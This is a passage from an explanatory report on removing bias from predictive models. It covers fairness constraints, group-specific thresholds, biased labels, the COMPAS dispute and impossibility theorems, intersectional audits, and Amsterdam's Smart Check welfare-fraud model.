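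In each round, the multipliers raise the penalty for selecting people from one group and lower it for another. For equal selection rates, the penalty for selecting someone from group a changes by λₐ ÷ pₐ − Σλ, where λₐ is the group's multiplier, pₐ is its share of the data, and Σλ is the sum of the multipliers for all groups. If men and women each make up half the data, and the multiplier is 0.05 for men and zero for women, the penalty rises by 0.05 for selecting a man and falls by 0.05 for selecting a woman.

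Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with earlier ones on four datasets, used to predict income, reoffending, success in the US bar exam and whether someone had a prestigious occupation. Reweighing often left a substantial disparity. The new method generally matched or beat the others, and most methods could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was the Dutch census data on occupations, where error rose the most in relative terms.

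Meeting a constraint on averages does not guarantee that everyone in the disadvantaged group benefits. Baumann identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

### Different thresholds for different groups

A developer can also leave the model alone and change the cutoffs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, propose choosing a separate threshold for each group so that people with the same outcome have the same chance of selection. Their weaker criterion, equal opportunity, applies only to people with the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who repay:

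P(selected | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(selected | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equalised odds, the stronger criterion, also requires equal selection rates among people with the unfavourable outcome, Y = 0. In the hiring example, a cutoff of 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women would achieve equal opportunity. Every man and woman managers had hired would pass, and so would the 200 qualified women they had turned away.

Hardt and colleagues compared fairness rules using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They calculated the profit of a hypothetical lender that makes money only on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With one threshold for all races, the lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity would bring in 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%. Equalised odds is less profitable than equal opportunity because the lender has to classify every group as poorly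 as the one whose defaults the score predicts worst. The lender also has to decide some cases at random, because no set of fixed thresholds would equalise approval rates among both repayers and defaulters.

Hardt and colleagues think the lender should bear these costs, since it can reduce them by collecting better information and applicants cannot. They advise adjusting thresholds only when better data and features are no longer an option. They also warn that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased.

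### When a constraint recovers the right decisions

The losses in accuracy in these tests are measured against the recorded labels. If the labels are biased, some of the predictions counted as errors are improvements. In the hiring example, a model that selected every qualified applicant and no one else would be entirely right, but its selections would differ from the managers' decisions for 200 of the 2,000 applicants, so its measured error rate would be 10%.

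*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that a fairness constraint can lead a model trained on biased labels to the most accurate decisions. To see how, suppose the managers were harsher and hired only 200 of the 500 qualified women, and a program looks for the rule that best matches their decisions.

| Rule | Disagreements with managers | Share of hired men selected | Share of hired women selected |
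|---|---|---|---|
| Select qualified men only | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Select everyone qualified | 300 | 100% | 100% |
| Select nobody | 700 | 0% | 0% |

Without a constraint, the program chooses the first rule and rejects every woman. Equal opportunity rules this out, because the rule selects all the men whom managers hired and none of the women they hired. Under the constraint, the program could reject all the women only by rejecting all the men too, which would produce 700 disagreements. It therefore selects everyone who is qualified, although it was never given a correct set of labels.

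Blum and Stangl's theorem covers less tidy data. They let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, and η the probability that a person's true label differs from what the best possible rule predicts. Some of the group's positive and negative examples may be missing from the data, with shares β₊ and β₋ remaining, and a share ν of the remaining positives carries the wrong label. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

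(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and a similar inequality holds. The first rules out rejecting everyone, and the second rules out accepting everyone. For the harsher managers, r is 0.5, η is 0, both β values are 1 and ν is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4, and the condition holds. If the disadvantaged group makes up no more than a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the theorem works for any amount of this bias, provided some correctly labelled positives remain.

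The choice of constraint matters. Equalised odds would prevent the correct decision here, although it sounds stricter than equal opportunity. Selecting everyone qualified means selecting 300 of the 800 women the managers rejected and none of the 500 men they rejected, which looks like an unfair advantage for women when measured against the managers' decisions. Requiring equal selection rates would work in this example, but not if qualified women were missing from the file. If half of each group were qualified but half the qualified women's records had disappeared, only a third of the remaining women would be qualified. Selecting exactly the qualified people would then violate the requirement for equal selection rates.

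Reweighing can fail when two biases cancel out in the share of each group labelled qualified. In Blum and Stangl's example, a quarter of each group is qualified. Suppose there are 400 women, 100 of them qualified. The training data omits 200 of the 300 unqualified women and labels half of the qualified women as unqualified. It then contains 200 women, 50 of them labelled qualified, so the women's share is still a quarter, the same as the men's. Because reweighing compares only these shares, it would leave the data unchanged.

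*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any data distribution and any family of models, as long as the most accurate model in that family is fair and robust.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from an assumption about how people make biased judgements. They suppose that the person assigning the labels tries to be accurate, so the biased labels stay as close as possible to the true ones while still containing a certain amount of bias. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It follows that

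y_true(y | x) ∝ y_bias(y | x) × exp(Σₖ λₖcₖ(x, y))

where x stands for a person's features, cₖ expresses fairness constraint k, and λₖ is the size of the correction. If the constraint is equal selection rates, the formula multiplies the odds of a favourable label by a factor that depends only on the person's group. A factor of four, for example, would raise a recorded chance of 50% to 80%, and one of 90% to about 97%. Bias of this kind therefore affects uncertain cases most. The managers in the hiring example do not fit the assumption, because they turned away women who were certainly qualified.

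Jiang and Nachum's program finds the correction by trial and error. It trains a model, measures how far it violates the constraint, changes the weights on the training examples, and repeats. Unlike massaging, this leaves the recorded labels unchanged, which they consider legally safer, since a court might regard altered labels as falsified data. Their results for equal selection rates on three standard datasets show the error rate followed by the remaining violation of the constraint, in percentage points:

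| Method | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Income | High-crime communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.5%, 20.5 points | 14.2%, 11.7 points | 11.6%, 42.1 points |
| Adjusting outputs afterwards | 32.5%, 2.0 points | 16.6%, 1.3 points | 32.1%, 6.5 points |
| Constraints during training | 40.2%, 5.0 points | 20.5%, 2.0 points | 28.5%, 5.2 points |
| Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | 35.4%, 1.6 points | 16.5%, 0.4 points | 30.1%, 1.1 points |

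All the methods reduce the gap, but none is best on every measure. The comparison uses an older version of training constraints than that of Agarwal and colleagues. The table cannot show whether any method recovered the truth, because its error rates are measured against the recorded labels. Every correction more than doubled the apparent error in the communities data. Some of that increase may come from undoing bias, and some from ignoring real differences in crime.

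Jiang and Nachum therefore ran another test in which they knew the correct labels. They took MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and changed the labels of a randomly chosen 20% of the training images to "2". A model trained on the damaged labels identified 88.18% of unaltered test images correctly. Their correction raised this to 96.16%, close to the 97.85% of a model trained on the true labels. This is good evidence that the method can undo known damage, but the researchers also supplied the proportion of images that should be twos, about 10%. An employer would rarely know the equivalent figure for qualified applicants.

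### Predicting something better

The strongest practical case for removing bias comes from US healthcare. Hospitals and insurers use risk scores to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, organisations have used such tools on more than 200 million people in the United States.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used commercial tool. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the tool selected for extra help. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%.

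The tool did not use race as a feature. Its label was future healthcare spending, which the developer used as a stand-in for illness. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on white patients who were equally sick. The tool could therefore predict spending accurately for both groups and still underestimate how much care Black patients needed. A test for equal accuracy on the recorded label would not have detected this problem.

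The tool's manufacturer confirmed the result by repeating the analysis on nearly 3.7 million commercially insured patients, according to the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients. The news site HealthExec reports that the researchers then retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%, and that one of them, Sendhil Mullainathan, concluded that "label biases are fixable".

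This result is more convincing than the benchmark tests because the researchers could compare the tool's scores with a separate record of patients' health. Retraining the algorithm still left about a sixth of the measured disparity. The 84% reduction was also measured in the algorithm's predictions, and doesn't show how patients fared after hospitals adopted the retrained version.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the decisive problem in this case was the mismatch between cost and need, not model bias in the usual sense. On this view, the developer needed to examine the label before training, because standard validity checks would have approved cost as a reliable measure. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a tool for examining labels. Its developers compared total costs, avoidable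 costs and active chronic conditions as possible labels, and found that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the label that produced the least bias. But AEquity can only choose among outcomes already recorded.

### Debiasing that hides the bias

Removing bias is harder when there is no separate record to check against, as in models of language. Word embeddings, which many language programs used before today's large language models, represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Embeddings trained on news text placed "programmer" closer to "man" and "homemaker" closer to "woman". In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender bias as

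bias(w) = w · (he − she)

which is how far the word lies along the line from "she" to "he". They then removed this component from words that should be neutral, and "nurse", for instance, ended up no closer to "she" than to "he". In 2018 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that confined most gender information to a single number, which users could then discard. By the measure both teams used, the bias had largely gone.

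Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that gender bias remained in another form in debiased word embeddings. Although "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias and had a program sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict their original gender association, then tested it on 4,000 others, where random guessing would be right half the time.

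| Embedding | Clusters match original gender bias | Classifier identifies original gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, before debiasing | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, after debiasing | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| Standard embedding, for comparison with Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 98.65% |
| Zhao and colleagues' debiased embedding | 85.6% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the methods mostly hid the bias. In their example, a program that ranks résumés learns from past decisions to prefer some words typical of men's résumés, and could then extend that preference to similar words without ever using "he" or "she". They did not test such a program, and they chose the words with the strongest bias, so their figures do not show how much discrimination would result. The figures do show that a score of zero on the measure a method was designed to reduce is weak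 evidence that the bias is gone.

Newer language models have a similar problem. Neither step-by-step prompts for Llama 3 nor the later training of OLMo 3 removed the occupational stereotypes described earlier. Yet someone who measured only the overall share of women in OLMo 3's stories would conclude that the bias against women had disappeared or even reversed. This is a particular concern when employers use such models to screen applicants.

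### What each success had to assume

In the hiring example so far, the file has shown who was qualified. Suppose instead that it shows only who holds a relevant degree. Managers hired all 500 men with the degree and 300 of the 500 women with it. The other 200 women may have been just as capable, and the managers may have rejected them out of prejudice. Or the managers may have noticed at interview that these women lacked a skill the file does not record. The file would look the same in both cases. Dividing the women's scores by 0.6 would correct the bias in the first case but introduce an error in the second.

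Hardt and colleagues prove a more general version of this point with two hypothetical situations. In one, the score uses a feature such as the language someone speaks at home, which helps predict the outcome only because it reveals the person's group. In the other, the score uses income, which directly affects whether people repay loans and also differs between groups. Many people would consider only the first score discriminatory. But the outcomes, groups and scores are statistically related in exactly the same way in both situations, so no test that uses only these three can tell them apart.

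Each successful correction relied on an assumption or outside information to settle this question. Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, that the two groups are equally qualified, that the best rule is equally accurate for both, and that the bias affects qualified members of the disadvantaged group regardless of their other features. Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion and that the biased labels are close to them. The healthcare researchers needed fewer assumptions because they had records of illness. But people who see doctors less often may also have fewer of their conditions diagnosed, in which case the new label would still understate their needs.

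Evidence from outside the record can sometimes support these assumptions. Blum and Stangl defend theirs by pointing to crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Health surveys provide such evidence for drug use, and random checks could provide it for welfare claims, but employers rarely have anything comparable.

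## Why does some bias remain after correction?

Some bias usually remains after correction because past records don't show how much of a gap between groups is unfair, measures of fairness conflict, audits miss small groups, and populations change after a model enters use. Only the conflict between measures is mathematically certain, and it rules out less than people often assume.

### What past records leave open

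In the hiring example, managers hired 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Suppose the company never recorded who was qualified. Suppose also that managers hired only qualified people and never turned away a qualified man. The hiring rate for women is then the share who were qualified multiplied by the share of qualified women whom managers accepted. Many pairs of numbers multiply to 30%, including these:

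| How much of the gap prejudice explains | Women who were qualified | Qualified women accepted | Women hired | Qualified women refused, per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 50% | 60% | 30% | 200 |
| Half of it | 40% | 75% | 30% | 100 |
| None of it | 30% | 100% | 30% | 0 |

All three histories would leave identical records. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Data on a million applicants would make the 30% more precise but wouldn't separate its two factors. Selecting half the women would correct the gap if prejudice explains all of it, but would hire 200 unqualified women for every 1,000 who applied if prejudice explains none of it. Even in that case, the gap could be historical bias in the strict sense, because women may have had fewer chances to become qualified.

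The reoffending figures behind the COMPAS dispute have the same weakness. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) analysed data in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again within two years. Those would be the true reoffending rates if police caught every reoffender, but the same figures would arise if 60% of each group reoffended and police caught 85% of the black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. Chouldechova accepts that uneven detection could make tests of fairness misleading, and cites FBI statistics showing that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

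Evidence from outside the record can sometimes distinguish between the explanations. In a matched audit, researchers send employers pairs of applications that differ only in one trait, such as the applicant's sex. Prejudice would explain the whole gap in the hiring example if equally qualified women received 60% as many offers as men, and none of it if they received as many. But fictitious applicants rarely get further than an invitation to interview, and the audit tests today's managers, who may not have made the old decisions.

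Random selection is more direct. The company could hire 100 of its female applicants at random and see how many could do the job. It should find about 50 if prejudice explains the whole gap and about 30 if it explains none. The margin of error for a sample of 100 is nearly ten points either way, so a result of 40 would not settle how much of the gap prejudice explains. The company would also have to hire dozens of people who could not do the work, which few employers would accept. A welfare office can check random claims far more cheaply.

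Employers usually have some data on how the people they hired later performed, but it may not distinguish between the three histories above. Every woman hired in those histories was qualified, so the women hired would perform equally well in each. Performance data would be more useful if managers had held women to a higher standard, since the women they hired would then tend to outperform the men. The careers of rejected women at other companies could also help, unless those companies shared the prejudice. An organisation that has only its own records therefore cannot solve the identification problem, though the problem is much less serious for one that can afford to collect better evidence.

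### The COMPAS dispute

Even a perfect record would not let a model satisfy every measure of fairness. The COMPAS dispute made this widely known. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the newsroom obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. It kept the people whom the county had scored before trial and matched them with later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 or more as higher risk. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. For the defendants it could follow that long, its tables give these results:

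| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

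ProPublica emphasised the middle two rows, where both kinds of error disadvantaged black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, emphasised the last row. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that the scores were racially biased.

Some critics said ProPublica had set the cutoff for higher risk too low. Chouldechova found that large differences in error rates remained at a higher cutoff and among defendants with few previous offences. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants' odds of having received a high score were still 1.72 times those of white defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

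*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a more serious problem with the data. A mistake in assembling the dataset inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorts the last row of the table, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' findings are linked by arithmetic. Take a group of N people, and let p be its base rate and FNR its false negative rate. The model correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flags that are right, or one minus the false discovery rate. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong flags:

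pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

The false positive rate, FPR, is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, and the base rates are 50% and 30%. Among 1,000 people in the first group, 500 have the outcome. The model flags 400 of them and wrongly flags 100 of the other 500, so the false positive rate is 20%. Among 1,000 people in the second group, 300 have the outcome. The model flags 240 of them and wrongly flags 60 of the other 700, so the false positive rate is 8.6%.

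The identity also gives a rough idea of how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. If PPV and the false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the recorded base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9.

A developer could equalise the false positive rates and keep PPV equal by letting the false negative rates differ. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would then miss about 70% of black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to equalise both error rates and let PPV differ. Suppose COMPAS had made errors in each group at the rates ProPublica found for all defendants together, 32% for false positives and 37% for false negatives. Its flags would then have been right for 67% of flagged black defendants and 56% of flagged white defendants. The gap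 in PPV, the measure Northpointe used, would have been more than 11 points, this time to the disadvantage of white defendants.

If a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, the gap that ProPublica found would mean that, among defendants who were not going to reoffend, black defendants served about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone applies a cutoff. They consider three conditions:

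- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. To see why, let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so for each group

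p = px + (1 − p)y

If x and y are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(x − y)

Either the base rates p₁ and p₂ are equal, or x − y = 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the second case means everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at the scores, so it applies to judges and caseworkers as much as to software.

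*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) brings several such results together. It compares three requirements for scores across groups: the same overall distribution, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for a given score. When base rates differ between groups, no useful score can meet any two of these exactly unless it predicts perfectly.

### How much the theorems rule out

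These theorems show that perfect equality on all the measures at once is impossible when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but one measure can still improve without making another worse. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, suppose better data raise PPV from 0.8 to 0.9 in both groups and leave FNR at 0.2. The false positive rate falls from 20% to 8.9% in the first group and from 8.6% to 3.8% in the second. The gap between them shrinks from 11.4 to 5.1 percentage points, and none of the three measures gets worse for either group.

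Whether this counts as progress towards equality depends partly on how one measures the gap. The false positive rate in the first group is still 2.3 times that in the second. Any imperfect model with equal PPV and FNR will have this same ratio, because it depends only on the base rates. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which proves further impossibility results, measures unfairness by such ratios rather than by differences, which are more common. People judged by the model might reasonably care about both the ratio and the difference, since a ratio of 2.3 matters less when wrongful flags are rare.

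Small differences may also be acceptable. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners seldom need exact equality and often would accept a gap of a few percentage points. They begin with overall accuracy and the two error rates. Suppose each may differ between groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by ε, where ε is at least 2γ. The share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that remain possible is

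4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

With a tolerance of five points, this is 75% when the base-rate gap is 20 points and 100% when the gap is 10 points. Many of these combinations describe models too inaccurate to use, so the percentages overstate how much choice a developer has.

They found no such formula for PPV, which matters more when an organisation can act on only a few cases. Instead, they counted possible solutions by computer and found more when base rates were close to 50% and when a larger share of flags was right.

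In the COMPAS figures, letting error rates differ between the groups can narrow the gap in positive predictive value (PPV). With identical error rates, the gap was over 11 points. If each error rate could differ by five points, the gap could fall to about six, which is still slightly above a five-point limit.

Bell and colleagues also looked for acceptable selections in five real datasets on school exams, loans, diabetes and US census topics such as employment. They tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of grouping people. In 29 of the 32, some selection kept the differences between groups in PPV and both error rates within a small margin for at least one list size. This was possible for racial groups in New York whose base rates differed by more than 20 points, but not for rural and urban students taking a German exam in Ukraine, where the gap was 18 points and the outcome was rare,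 at about 11% overall.

The main weakness of this test is that the program selected people using their actual outcomes, so it could find a fair selection that no model could make from the features available beforehand. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that can make such a selection is a separate problem. Their result does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also prove an approximate version of their theorem. It shows that as the permitted differences shrink towards zero, the data must approach perfect prediction or equal base rates. A tolerance of five points can still allow a substantial difference in base rates.

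Another common worry is that fairness makes a model less accurate. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested this on four problems in which an organisation could help only a limited number of cases:

- A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going to jail.
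- San Jose, California, needed to decide which apartment buildings to inspect for safety.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find 10,000 students at risk of dropping out.
- A hypothetical programme would help 1,000 requests for classroom funding on the website DonorsChoose.

For programmes that offer help, the researchers considered it most important to reach the same share of people in need in each group, which is equivalent to equalising the false negative rate. In Kansas, the uncorrected model reached white people who later went to jail at a rate 50% higher than others, and the largest disparity, among students in El Salvador, was as high as 250%. The researchers then gave each group its own cutoff, without changing the total number selected. This substantially reduced the disparities, and the share of selections that were correct changed by no more than one percentage point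 in any of the four settings.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that when a programme can help only a few people, the cutoff is high, and many people just above and just below it need help. In their account, replacing some of those above the cutoff with people just below it therefore reduces accuracy only slightly. They expect accuracy to fall more when a programme selects more people, or when the data are much worse at predicting need for one group. They measured only one kind of fairness, and judged accuracy by recorded outcomes such as jail bookings, which may reflect unequal policing.

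*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites research on approximate fairness as evidence that the trade-offs are often smaller in practice than the impossibility theorems suggest. More theoretical work looks for combinations of fairness criteria that the theorems do not rule out. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar found in 2021 that, under certain conditions, a developer can keep a score calibrated and still make decisions from it with equal error rates. This is consistent with Chouldechova's identity, because a calibrated score does not guarantee that flags are right equally often in each group.

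The conflict between measures is certain but often small. It matters most when base rates differ widely, the model predicts poorly, or the law requires near-exact equality on several measures. Otherwise, an organisation may be able to choose the measure that matters most and keep the others within reasonable limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests basing this choice on the kind of decision. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a medical screening test that leads to follow-up checks, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone.

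### Small and overlapping groups

A model can pass a test for each protected characteristic and still treat some combinations of them very unequally. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a model that selects all black men and white women and nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, the selection rates are:

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
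|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An audit by sex alone or race alone would find no difference. Real models are rarely this extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), researchers have found that models corrected by common methods, such as reweighting and adjusting outputs, often pass tests on single characteristics but show substantial gaps for groups that combine them.

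Auditors could test every combination of protected characteristics, but the number grows quickly. With 18 yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which ones a group must have. Kearns and colleagues show that a moderate amount of data can be enough to estimate rates for all of these groups, and that computation is the harder problem. Finding a group with an unusually high false positive rate amounts to finding a rule that predicts, from protected characteristics, whom the model will wrongly flag. This is a machine learning problem that no known method solves efficiently in every case.

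Ordinary learning methods often work well on such problems in practice. Kearns and colleagues use them in a procedure that alternates between an "auditor," which searches for the group that the current model treats worst, and a "learner," which adjusts the model in response. On data about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, the procedure produced models that had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of groups and kept some predictive value.

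Correction can still leave large disparities in very small groups. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's disparity by its share of the population and require the result not to exceed a limit. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up half the population can differ from the average by at most two percentage points, while a group that makes up 2% can differ by up to 50.

This leniency is reasonable because error rates measured in small groups are unstable. If a model wrongly flags 10% of correct claims, an audit of 20 people with correct claims has a 12% chance of finding no wrongful flags and a 13% chance of finding a rate of 20% or more. Demanding equality for every conceivable group would also be meaningless, because any imperfect model is unfair to the "group" of people it misclassifies.

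Overlapping groups also worsen the conflict between fairness measures. Bell and colleagues point out that dividing people by both race and sex produces differences in base rates at least as large as those from dividing by either one alone, and usually larger. This leaves fewer models that could satisfy several measures at once.

A list of fairness measures can be incomplete in the same way as a list of groups. For example, two groups may have equal selection rates at a cutoff of 0.8 and very different rates at 0.6. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' data differ, for any finite list of such tests, some model can pass them all and fail another. They conclude that no checklist can certify a model as fair, though they also show that a well-chosen list misses less as it gets longer. However, the test a model fails may concern a difference between the groups that nobody would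 consider unfair.

The difficulty comes mostly from a lack of effort when groups are of a reasonable size, and an organisation can reduce it with more data and better searches, but for very small groups there is a lasting limit on what anyone can know.

### Populations that change after training

A correction fits the population that supplied the training data, so a change in that population can undo it even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example, the two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and 80% of flags are right in each. If the second group's base rate later rises to 40%, perhaps because a recession makes claims more complicated, and the model's error rates stay the same, about 86% of flags in that group will be right, compared with 80% in the other.

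Rodolfa and colleagues tested how serious this is by choosing each group's cutoff on one set of cases and applying it to later ones, over several periods. In Kansas, the uncorrected models reached white people at a rate 40% to 100% higher than the rate for black people. With separate cutoffs, the two rates stayed close to equal over time. Results for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of each cohort, varied considerably more.

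The variation was greatest when the researchers chose the best-performing model separately for each group. They suspected that the model that scored best on a small group often did so by chance. When they increased the Hispanic share of the data to more than 20%, this method performed about as well as using one model for everyone. Drift and small samples can therefore reinforce each other.

These tests used historical data, so they could not show how people would respond to the model. Such responses may increase bias, as in the feedback loops described earlier, but they can also reduce it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* proves that, if people adjust their behaviour to the decision rule, there can be rules that equalise both error rates and PPV, even when the groups face different costs. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect rule can do this only if it also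 makes the groups' base rates equal. If checks led enough people in the higher-rate group to file correct claims, for instance, the base rates would match and the original conflict would disappear. The proof applies to a model of behaviour, so a welfare office would still have to find such a rule and show that claimants responded as predicted.

The evidence that drift undoes corrections is weaker than the case for the other limits, and in Kansas the main improvement lasted. But a single test before launch cannot rule out drift. In Amsterdam, the groups most often wrongly flagged by a reweighted welfare model differed between testing and a live pilot.

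## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare-fraud model?

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city found bias in the model, corrected it, and then abandoned the project when a different bias appeared in a live pilot in 2023. The case is unusually well documented because Amsterdam released the model and its paperwork. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated it together and described it in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), published by the Pulitzer Center.

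When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, but they can still delay money that people need. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

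### How the city built the model

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can reveal ethnic background. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from the features, so staff can see how much each one raised or lowered a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

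When the model flagged an application, one enforcement employee first checked whether it deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the final decision, according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labeled each case as "investigation-worthy" or not, and the city admitted that these labels were subjective. The training data also differed greatly from the population the model would score. More than half the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

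### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
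| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the fourth it was biased against Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the Dutch people it flagged had done nothing to warrant investigation.

The groups' base rates help to explain the disagreement. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that did not warrant investigation, so the base rate is

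p = 1 − false positive share ÷ false positive rate

This gives 1 − 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or about 60%, for non-Dutch applicants and 1 − 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or about 47%, for Dutch applicants. Both figures are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so they probably come from a selected set of cases rather than from welfare applicants in general. Part of the 13-point difference may come from real errors in applications, and part from earlier decisions about whom to investigate and what to count as worth investigating.

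The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person who undergoes it, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) likewise advises developers to compare false positives when a model's intervention hurts people. An office can also calculate the false positive share without knowing whether the people it did not flag should have been flagged, because it needs only the number of wrong flags in each group and the group's size.

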